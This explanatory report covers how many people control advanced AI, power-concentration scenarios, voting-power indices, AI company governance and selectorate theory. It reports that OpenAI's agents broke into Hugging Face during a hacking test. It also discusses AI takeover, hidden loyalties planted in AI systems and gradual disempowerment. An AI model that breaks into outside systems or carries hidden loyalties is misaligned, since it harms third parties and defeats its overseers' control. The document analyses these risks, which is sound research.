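# The number of people who control advanced AI: what it measures, and how concentration of control is modelled

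## What does it mean to count the people who control advanced AI?

The number of people who control advanced AI is the number of people with a real say over what the most capable AI systems do, and so over large decisions about the future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the large-scale consequences of AI, calls these people powerholders in *The value of moral diversity*. The number has become a topic because large projects have so far needed many workers, and AI may change that. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that AI workforces could let a small group work on that scale without first persuading that many employees that the work is acceptable.

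The number could come out anywhere between none and all:

- Nobody. AI systems decide how society develops, and neither voters nor a dictator can redirect them.
- One person. A head of state or a company chief commands AI systems that do the work of the ministers, officers and staff who could once have refused.
- About ten. A closed council of officials and executives directs the leading AI project.
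- Thousands. Most wealth and influence go to the people who own the AI companies and the machines.
- A national electorate. One country outgrows the rest of the world, and its voters choose the government that holds the AI.
- Everyone. All living adults take part, through a common vote or through AI systems of their own.

This report examines the claim that outcomes improve as more people control advanced AI. 80,000 Hours makes the usual case for it. Extremists rarely get to commit mass atrocities when they need the support of a large part of the population, but a handful of rulers who answer to nobody don't need that support. A small group would also carry a narrow set of values into the future and might never question them. 80,000 Hours puts a fair amount of weight on intuition and admits that the more specific arguments are brittle.

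There are several reasons to doubt that more powerholders are better. In Forethought's simple models, the benefit of extra powerholders levels off somewhere between ten thousand and a million, and it can reverse if one reckless person is able to wreck everything, though Forethought suspects that considerations outside the models, such as fairness, push the best number higher. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human), Seth Herd argues that the fewer people control such AI at first, the better, because secure rulers tend to improve and rivals tend to do harm. Even the step from nobody to one person is disputed, as in Tom Davidson's essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. One reader commented under it that the forum's community had given embarrassingly little thought to whether human control of AI would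 be good, and added that they were not confident that control by the US government would be. The number of powerholders may also matter less than their character, the checks on them and the chance of undoing the arrangement.

### What a powerholder has

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance.

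The mention of resistance matters when counting powerholders, because "power" also has a looser sense. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-over, the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients can do more as well. Similarly, a consumer AI product can give millions of people more power-to without giving them any say in what the most capable systems do, so using AI does not by itself make someone a powerholder.

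There are also different kinds of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong (not the 80,000 Hours profile with the same main title), uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. A senior FBI official has plenty of political power but may have no way of becoming very rich or famous. A list of the people with most of the money would therefore differ from a list of the people who command armed forces. The post's author expects concentration to end in political power, since the other three kinds tend to convert into it.

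*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone in control can choose goals and change them later. They can observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. They work through people or machines whose goals fit well enough with their own. In these terms, meaningful control of an AI system is the practical ability to change what it does on important matters. A director who can vote to retrain a model but cannot find out what it is doing today does not have meaningful control.

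Chin and colleagues also hold that groups can be in control, and that control is always relative to somebody and at some level. This complicates the count. A council of nine may steer an AI project even though no member can do so alone, and an electorate of a hundred million may choose a government even though each vote has almost no effect. A count that treats the council as one controller leaves out its nine members. Counting every voter as a full powerholder overstates each voter's power, which is one reason numerical measures of concentration weight people by their shares.

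### Control on paper and control in practice

80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the number of people who officially control advanced AI comes to differ from the number who actually do. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, merges American AI development into one classified project under an Oversight Council of government officials and lab executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another firm, Paradox AI, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two firms' AI systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options, and the firms' security protocols determine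 what the other members can read.

Nine people and an elected president formally run this project, but a few executives control it in practice. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that such an outcome is likely, but the mechanism is ordinary because whoever supplies a committee's facts already makes many of its decisions. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the profile's author, Rose Hadshar of Forethought, likewise describes extreme power concentration as a small group's de facto control over global political and economic decisions.

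The official number can also be too low. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have needed a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could stage a coup. So a dictatorship with one official ruler has usually had many powerholders. If AI systems carried out a ruler's orders directly, a count of one might be close to accurate for the first time.

People can also hold power without using it. The executives in the scenario could seize the council but see no need to. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, treats power over others as the ability to control what they do, whether or not anyone exercises it. On that reading, the executives hold power over the council as soon as they are able to seize it, and an observer who counted only the people seen making decisions would notice them too late.

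### One system or many

Ten people can control advanced AI jointly, by sharing one system under some rule for reaching decisions, or separately, with a system each. The count is ten in both cases. A person who wants to do something drastic has to win over enough of the others if control is joint, but can act alone if it is separate, in which case the other nine must rely on deterrence or defence.

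Herd's argument depends on this distinction. He thinks a small cooperative group controlling a single superintelligence would have most of the advantages of a single ruler and would probably be safer, because an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to get full control. He would also like a democratic process to direct that group. He fears a situation where several rivals, or members of the general public, each have their own AI, because he expects such systems to be able to improve themselves and invent weapons. His preference for few over many is therefore largely a preference for joint over separate control. Someone could share his worry about rival systems and still want millions of people to have a vote over one shared system.

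Another possible count is the number of projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares one Western effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) with several. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably be net bad because of the risk of power concentration. But the number of projects doesn't determine how many people control them. A single project that answers to a legislature could be controlled by more people than five projects that each answer to a chief executive.

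### The assumption that AI obeys

Most of this debate assumes that AI is operator-aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people directing it want, whatever their aims. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* states this assumption explicitly but calls it "a tall ask". Herd thinks it fairly likely that the first generally intelligent systems will follow their operators' instructions or intentions rather than act on their own values.

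The count means little without the assumption that people can control the AI. Suppose ten people hold all the passwords to a system that pursues goals other than theirs. The number of people who control it in practice is zero, and it would still be zero if the whole electorate had the passwords. Bales calls the condition in which humans have lost their influence over the shape of civilisation "disenfranchisement". In that condition, neither democratic consultation nor a dictator's whims can shape civilisation.

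AI systems can also be more or less obedient. Some researchers want to train them to follow the law even against an operator's orders. If ten people controlled such systems, the count would still be ten, but none of them could order the AI to carry out a coup, so a small number would be less dangerous. Doubt about whether an AI will obey can also reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours notes that people who suspect their AI is misaligned may be less willing to seize power with it, since it might turn on them.

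### Who ends up with power, and whether anyone planned it

In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar sorts the ways power could become concentrated on a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether humans or AIs end up with the power. The other is whether the cause is deliberate power-seeking or what she calls emergent dynamics, a drift towards concentration that nobody plans. Deliberate power-seeking includes a coup by a company chief with loyal AI systems, and an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own aims. Emergent dynamics could concentrate power in human hands if automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, or in favour of AIs through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people.

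A commenter objected that every system that survives seeks power in some sense, and suggested that the second axis was really about timescale. Hadshar's test is instead whether some actor consciously tries to concentrate power. She placed a cabal of politicians with a ten-year plan to slide into dictatorship near the power-seeking end, even though the plan is slow. She placed another case near the opposite end, even if it takes only a few months: AI becomes extremely persuasive before people have defences, and competitors fail to agree not to deploy it. She concedes that the concept is messy, treats both axes as spectrums, and sees no obvious reason for a strong preference between human and AI concentration.

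Hadshar also separates two outcomes that a count of human powerholders doesn't distinguish. In power concentration, a small number of actors, human or AI, come to hold most power. In a power shift, many actors still hold power, but none of them is human. The human count would be zero both under a single AI ruler and with many competing AI systems, though these would be very different worlds. She has no firm view on which is more likely.

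### How few is too few?

Stead and Hobbs use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only for cases that meet three conditions: AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A person or group can acquire power by having better models than anyone else, through a lead that compounds over years or a sudden burst in which AI improves AI. They can also acquire it suddenly by hacking AI systems or giving them a hidden loyalty, or gain it by controlling chips and data centres or combining AI with an older advantage such as a security service. The disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic, where epistemic refers to control over what people know and believe. Entrenchment, often called lock-in, begins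 when rulers no longer need a coalition, when workers and soldiers have no leverage from refusing to work or fight, or when no rival can catch up. The definition therefore excludes a company that grows enormously rich from AI while most people keep a real say, and a coup that collapses after a year.

The definition refers to actors, which can be groups as well as individuals, and it gives no number. A democracy with hundreds of millions of voters could be the single actor if its economy far outgrew everyone else's, and most of humanity would still be outside it.

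Some people who worry about concentration of control mostly fear one ruler or a handful, while others also fear hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. This disagreement affects what to guard against. Forethought concludes from its models that coups by small groups are more important to prevent than diffuse forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. It adds that a small headcount tends to overstate how diverse the group is. Its models assume that any two powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people, but people who seize power together are likely to share a background and an outlook, so ten officials from one administration would bring less variety than ten strangers.

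The 80,000 Hours profile describes today's world as unequal but far from either extreme. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and by the profile's figures no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6%, and revenue overstates its share of output because it includes the cost of the goods it resells. The United States may earn slightly more than a quarter. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* puts it at 26% of world GDP, with 4.2% of the world's people. The profile counts concentration as extreme when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No single institution does so today, not even the most powerful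 government, and a successful coup in one country would not by itself meet that definition.

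## How is concentration of control measured, and what do the measures show for today's AI companies?

Suppose ten people share control of an AI project, and one has 90% of the votes while the other nine split the remaining 10%. A head count gives ten powerholders, but in practice one person controls the project, because the other nine can't outvote that person even together. Researchers correct for this by weighting people by the size of their shares, or by working out how often each person's vote decides the result.

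### The effective number

The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed the effective number in 1979 to compare party systems. A parliament with two big parties and eight tiny ones works much more like a two-party system than a ten-party one, and they wanted a figure that reflected this. To calculate it, square each holder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

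$$N = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the first holder's share, $p_2$ the second's, and so on. Ten equal holders have 10% each, so the squared shares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. In the project where one person has 90%, the squared shares add up to about 0.81 and the effective number is 1.23.

The sum of squares is also called the Herfindahl index, and American competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave a market too concentrated. It equals the chance that two votes drawn at random belong to the same holder.

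The formula works for shares of anything, so the result depends on what is being divided. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts the stake of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at only about 2% of the company, but he belongs to a group of seven founders who will hold most of its votes. He therefore counts for much more when the formula is applied to votes than when it is applied to ownership.

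### Voting power

Votes are a better guide to control than wealth, but power doesn't rise in proportion to votes. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in 1965 about the county board of Nassau County, New York. Its six representatives had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three representatives with the most votes could pass a measure, and nothing could pass without two of them. The other three representatives therefore could not affect any result, even though one of them had 21 votes, 18% of the total.

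Banzhaf's index starts from a list of every group of voters that could win. A voter is decisive in a group if the group would lose without that voter. The index counts how often each voter is decisive and divides that count by the total for all voters.

Take three shareholders, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes, where a proposal needs more than half. Three groups can win:

| Voting yes | Votes | Who is decisive |
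|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C have only 50 votes between them, which isn't enough to win. A is decisive three times, and B and C once each, so A has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each, even though B has 49 votes and C has one.

Now suppose B sells one vote to A, which makes the split 51, 48 and 1. A wins every vote alone, and B and C have no power at all. The effective number can be calculated from the shares of votes or from the shares of power:

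| Split of votes | Shares of power | Effective number by votes | Effective number by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 49 / 1 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.04 | 2.27 |
| 51 / 48 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 2.04 | 1 |

The sale gives one person sole control but hardly changes the effective number by votes. When someone is near a majority, the effective number by power is the better measure.

Banzhaf's index assumes that every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index instead assumes that voters join a proposal one at a time in random order, and measures how often each voter creates the majority. For the 50/49/1 split it gives 67%, 17% and 17%, and an effective number of 2. The two indices give the same result for the 51/48/1 split. Neither accounts for who tends to agree with whom, which matters a great deal inside companies.

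A single share of power also combines the ability to block a decision with the ability to get one passed. For AI, these include the ability to stop a training run and the ability to start one. The sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. With 50 votes, A can block anything but can't pass anything alone. All three winning groups need A, so A's power to prevent action is 100%. Of the five losing groups (counting the empty one), three would win if A joined, so A's power to initiate action is 60%.

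### Control through chains of ownership

Companies own shares in one another, so someone can control a company without appearing on its list of shareholders. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced these chains of ownership across the world economy. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 commercial database and followed the chains in both directions, up to the corporations' shareholders and down to the companies they held shares in. The resulting network had 600,508 firms and shareholders and about a million ownership ties.

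Vitali and colleagues then turned ownership into control. In the simplest of their models, whoever owns more than half of a firm has full control of it and the other shareholders have none. If a holding company owns 60% of a chipmaker, which owns 60% of a cloud firm, the holding company's indirect stake in the cloud firm is only 36%, but it controls the cloud firm through the chipmaker. They added up the revenue of all the firms that each shareholder controlled, directly or through other firms. They also corrected for loops, in which two firms own parts of each other, because plain addition would count the same control several times.

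Vitali and colleagues found that 737 holders, 0.61% of the total, had 80% of the control over the revenue of all the corporations. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% accounting for 80% of it. A core of 147 corporations, closely linked by shareholdings in one another, had nearly 40% of the control. The concentration remained when they switched to models in which minority shareholders keep some influence.

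Vitali and colleagues call the core a "super-entity", but they add that no study had shown or ruled out that it had ever acted as a bloc. Their study therefore doesn't prove that a small bloc runs the world economy, though it is often cited as proof. Financial firms make up much of the core, and they often hold shares without trying to run the companies, so the figures measure the control these holders could exert. Based on the study, the number of powerholders could be 737, 147 or, if the core always acted together, one.

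The method would also miss some of the people who control AI companies today, because it infers control from economic ownership. The share that gives Anthropic's founders most of the votes carries no right to the company's profits or assets, so the method would give it no weight.

### Two proposals for measuring power over AI

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a measure made for AI, and they doubt that one number can describe anyone's power. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power over others as a relation between one actor, A, and another, B. An AI company may have a lot of power over a university that needs its money and models, and much less over a government. The index would therefore have a separate entry for each pair of actors, with these components:

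- Bases: the resources A can draw on, such as data, money, chips or legal authority.
- Means: how A uses them, for example by passing a law or funding research.
- Scope: which of B's actions A can affect.
- Degree: how much A changes the probability of each action.
- Costs: what it costs A to exert influence, and what it costs B to comply.

Kim and colleagues start with four groups: universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments. They have not measured anything yet, and recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. They provisionally think the widest gaps are between the technology sector and everyone else, because cheaper hardware, private investment and more capable models have all added to the sector's resources.

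Kim and colleagues accept that the indicators will be rough. A count of press releases, for example, is only weak evidence of who sets the political agenda. The index has two other weaknesses as a way to count powerholders. First, it treats whole groups as single actors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version might split the technology sector into ten or so groups, but a company run by one person would still look the same as a company run by a committee. Second, the index focuses on power that actors exercise and leaves out power they hold in reserve, like that of the executives in the 80,000 Hours scenario.

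Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want to give AI systems the objective of increasing human power and spreading it fairly. This requires a way to add up the power of many people. Their method gives most of the weight to people with little power, whereas Kim and colleagues set out to track the powerful.

They begin with one person and a wide range of goals that person might have. For each goal, they estimate the probability that the person could achieve it, discounted for delay. They raise each probability to a power (they suggest squaring it) and add up the results to get an effective number of achievable goals. Squaring gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably, so two goals that are certain to be achieved count as 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each together count as only 1.

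The next step combines people. If $X_h$ is the effective number of goals for person $h$, the simplest version of the total is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}$$

Two people who can each achieve 8 goals have a combined score of 2. If one can achieve 32 and the other only 2, the score drops to about 0.9, even though the product is the same. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the scoring formula from a list of conditions, one of which is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged. The formula meets this condition because one divided by an enormous number is almost zero, so an AI system with this objective would gain almost nothing by making a dictator stronger.

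Unlike the effective number, Heitzig and Potham's total reflects whether people outside the ruling group have power. If a committee of ten overthrows a dictator and everyone else stays powerless, the effective number rises from 1 to 10, but the total hardly changes.

This measure is less useful for counting the people who control AI, because it measures what Bales calls power-to, which people can gain without any say over the leading systems. It can't compare groups of different sizes, because each additional person with limited power lowers the total. It also requires a detailed model of the world and of how people behave. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves estimation and testing to a companion paper.

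### Who has the votes at five AI companies

No one has fully applied any of these proposals to the leading AI companies, but the two simpler measures require only data on votes and board seats. Anthropic is the easiest company to measure because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing.

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC casts the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

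If all the Class A holders voted together, the effective number calculated from votes would be 2.0, as it would be for two equally matched voters. Calculated from voting power, it is 1, because Founder LLC always wins. If Founder LLC decides by simple majority, each of its seven founders has a seventh of the power within it. Seven people therefore control these votes together, and none can do so alone. People who buy shares in the listing have no voting power on these matters in Banzhaf's sense.

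The seven founders could become fewer as some leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears. Three founders could therefore keep the majority indefinitely, and any two of them could decide how to use it.

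Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the directors and is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to act through the directors it elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of shares, side with them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

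Rules written for later can also differ from who has control on a given day. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the prospectus came out. The trust elected four of the seven seats, a majority, but one of those four was vacant, so its directors held three of the six filled seats. Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties, so his side would have won a split between the trust's directors and the rest.

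A casting vote greatly increases a director's power by Banzhaf's measure. With six directors, it is equivalent to giving Amodei two votes out of seven. His share of the power is then 33%, each of the other five has 13%, and the effective number is 5. Filling the vacant seat would make all seven directors equal again, as long as all of them attended.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

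OpenAI has published less about its voting arrangements. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that it confidentially filed draft listing papers in June 2026 and had not settled on a listing date. Its basic structure dates from October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit). According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control and Microsoft held roughly 27%. OpenAI says that the Foundation held about 26%, but that it alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The effective number is therefore 1 when measured by power to choose the board, whereas measured by shareholding it would be around 7 if the remaining owners were all small.

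That one controller is a board, which had about eight members when the structure took effect. Most of them, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business it oversaw. In June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Wider use of the technology would not change who appoints OpenAI's directors.

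Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in Meta's 2025 shareholder filing, and therefore all of the voting power. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had roughly a quarter of the votes each in 2025 and a little over half together. Each needs the other or many outside shareholders to win a vote, but nobody can outvote them when they agree. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Elon Musk had nearly four fifths of SpaceX's votes in American regulatory filings from the early 2020s, but these figures are older than the merger with xAI.

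| Company | Who can settle a board election | People |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for most seats, the founders for the rest | 5 + 7 |
| OpenAI | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | about 8 |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1 |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 1 |

In total, roughly two dozen people have formal control of five American companies. This count leaves out Chinese developers and anyone running an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to download. An effective number for the whole industry would need a weight for each company, but revenue, computing power and the quality of the best model would all give different weights, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

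### Who can start, stop or release a model

Shareholders choose directors, and directors choose a chief executive. The chief executive and senior researchers normally decide when to begin a training run. The board can threaten to replace the chief executive, which is a powerful threat, but doing so is a slow and blunt way to stop a run that may last only weeks. OpenAI has a more direct check on releases. When the Delaware attorney general accepted its restructuring in 2025, one of her conditions was that a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation have authority to halt the release of a model. According to The Standard, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

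The pauses of August and September 2026 are the best evidence of who uses this authority. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks), and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had more broadly paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

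Each company announced the pause as its own decision and was left to decide when to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pauses are good evidence that the people running these companies can stop their own training runs at short notice, but they don't show that anyone else can. Outsiders did have some influence, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

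Competition also limits what one company is willing to do. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to pace its progress. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If every leading company took that position, any one of them could block a joint slowdown but none could bring one about alone. By Coleman's measures, each would have high power to prevent action and low power to initiate it.

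On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The auditor can report a problem but can't stop a training run. Its voting power is zero, although a damaging report could influence people who do have votes. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord gives Clayton no legal power to stop a run either, so any such power would have to come from other US law.

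Governments can also put pressure on a company as large customers, as well as through lawmaking. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will appear in future. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, a department's budget is one of its bases of power, and giving or refusing contracts is one of its means of using that power. A count of the people with power over an AI company would therefore have to include some officials, each for a narrow set of decisions.

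Suppliers of computing power are more concentrated than the AI companies themselves. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. These shares give effective numbers of about 1.4 chip suppliers and 1.2 manufacturers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google competes with the companies that rent capacity from it.

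A supplier can slow an AI company down without having a board seat or any votes. A chip supplier can hold back next year's training runs by refusing to sell, but it can't easily stop a run on chips it has already delivered. A company that rents out data centres has more power, subject to its contracts, because an AI company it stopped serving would have to find the same capacity elsewhere.

These contracts also constrain the customer. Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's leaders can still order a pause, but a long one would be expensive because the company would have to keep paying for computers while delaying the models whose revenue is meant to cover them.

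### What the indices leave out

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board had the formal authority to do so, and an index of voting power would have given the directors all the power and the employees none. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

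The episode shows two kinds of power that votes don't measure. Altman had informal influence through his relationships with staff and investors, and it outlasted his job. The employees could refuse to work. That power mattered because OpenAI could not build its models without them, so it would matter less at a company where AI systems did most of the research. The number of people who could resist such a company's leaders could fall without any change in the formal votes.

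Common interests are harder to account for, because all the calculations above treat voters as independent and co-founders are not. If the two Amodei siblings always voted the same way in Founder LLC, they would act as one member with two votes, and the effective number would fall from 7 to 5. If all seven founders always agreed, it would be 1. Companies are not fully independent of each other either, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from the same few suppliers. Forethought warns that people who take power together tend to think alike, which also applies to people who hold shares together.

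Researchers can estimate this kind of agreement in a legislature from the published record of how each member voted. Company boards seldom publish how individual directors voted, and Founder LLC is a private company. Investors can learn from the prospectus that there are seven votes, but they cannot check how often the seven founders disagree.

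## How many people does a ruler need, and how could AI lower the number?

OpenAI's employees had no votes in November 2023, but they could bring Sam Altman back because the company couldn't run without them. Rulers of countries also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A president needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce something to tax. Political scientists developed selectorate theory to work out how many supporters a leader needs and how that number affects the way the leader governs. Its premise, as LessWrong's *Selectorate Theory* puts it, is that no leader can rule alone. The best-known statement of the theory is the 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors.

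### What supporters cost

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, S is the electorate and the voting rules determine W. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few dozen senior officials and generals. The terms also fit companies, where the shareholders are the selectorate.

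The leader can spend a budget on public goods and private goods, and keeps whatever is left over. Public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as a bribe or a state-granted monopoly, go only to people the leader picks. Most real policies mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of some African governments that bought all crops at a fixed price below the world market price, then gave out cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, whereas a government can limit subsidies to its friends.

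Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000. Spending all of it on a public good gives everyone in the country a benefit worth 5. Dividing it equally among the W supporters in the winning coalition gives each of them 1,000/W. The supporters prefer the public good only if 1,000/W is less than 5, so W has to be more than 200.

| Supporters needed (W) | Private payment to each | Public good, value to each | Supporters prefer |
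|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Public good |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | Private payment |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 | Private payment |

In a country of a million people, the public good costs 1,000 and is worth 5 to each person, or 5 million in total. A leader who depends on ten people will still be under pressure not to provide it, because splitting the 1,000 among the ten would give each of them 100 instead of 5. Even a generous leader would face this pressure, since a rival could win over the ten by promising them the money.

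The table shows the most each supporter could get. What they actually get depends on how easily the leader can lose them, which depends on the size of the selectorate, S, as well as on W. To take over, a rival must win enough of the leader's supporters to leave her with fewer than W, and must have at least W supporters of his own. He can promise defectors a place in his coalition, but once in power he can choose anyone in the selectorate. In the model, a defector's chance of keeping a place is W/S. The smaller this chance, the riskier it is to defect, so supporters stay loyal for less money.

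A simplified version of the model, with private payments only, shows how large this effect can be. Say that W is 10 and that a rival offers his whole first-year budget, 100 to each supporter. Supporters discount the future by 10% a year, which makes a permanent income starting next year worth nine times its annual amount. If the leader pays each supporter $g$ a year, staying is worth $10g$. Defecting is worth 100 now plus a W/S chance of the same income from next year on. The leader is safe if

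$$10g \geq 100 + 9g \times \frac{W}{S}$$

| Selectorate (S), with W = 10 | Chance of keeping a place | Payment to each supporter | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 18 | 818 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 899 |

Ten supporters can demand the entire budget if no one else could take their places, but about a tenth of it is enough to keep their support if a thousand people could.

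The same calculation works for W = 1, when the leader depends on one person. If nobody could replace that person, for example because they are the only engineer who can operate the security system, they can demand all 1,000. If a thousand people could do the job, the leader needs to pay only about 100. When W reaches zero, nobody can threaten to leave, so the leader keeps everything.

AI could therefore reduce W by doing the work of people whose support the ruler used to need. It could also reduce what the ruler must give the remaining supporters to keep them loyal. An official who knows that any new ruler would also run the ministry with AI has little hope of a place after a change of leader, and so has less reason to defect. A larger selectorate has much the same effect.

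### Problems with the theory

The model assumes that every member of the selectorate counts equally, wants the same things and receives the same payment. A general and a provincial party secretary don't count equally in a crisis. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of how well the theory explains autocracies, objects to these restrictive assumptions and raises two more basic problems. W and S are hard to define in countries without working rules for replacing a leader. The 2003 book's measurements of W and S are also flawed, which casts doubt on its findings, including those on how long rulers stay in power. The review concludes that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

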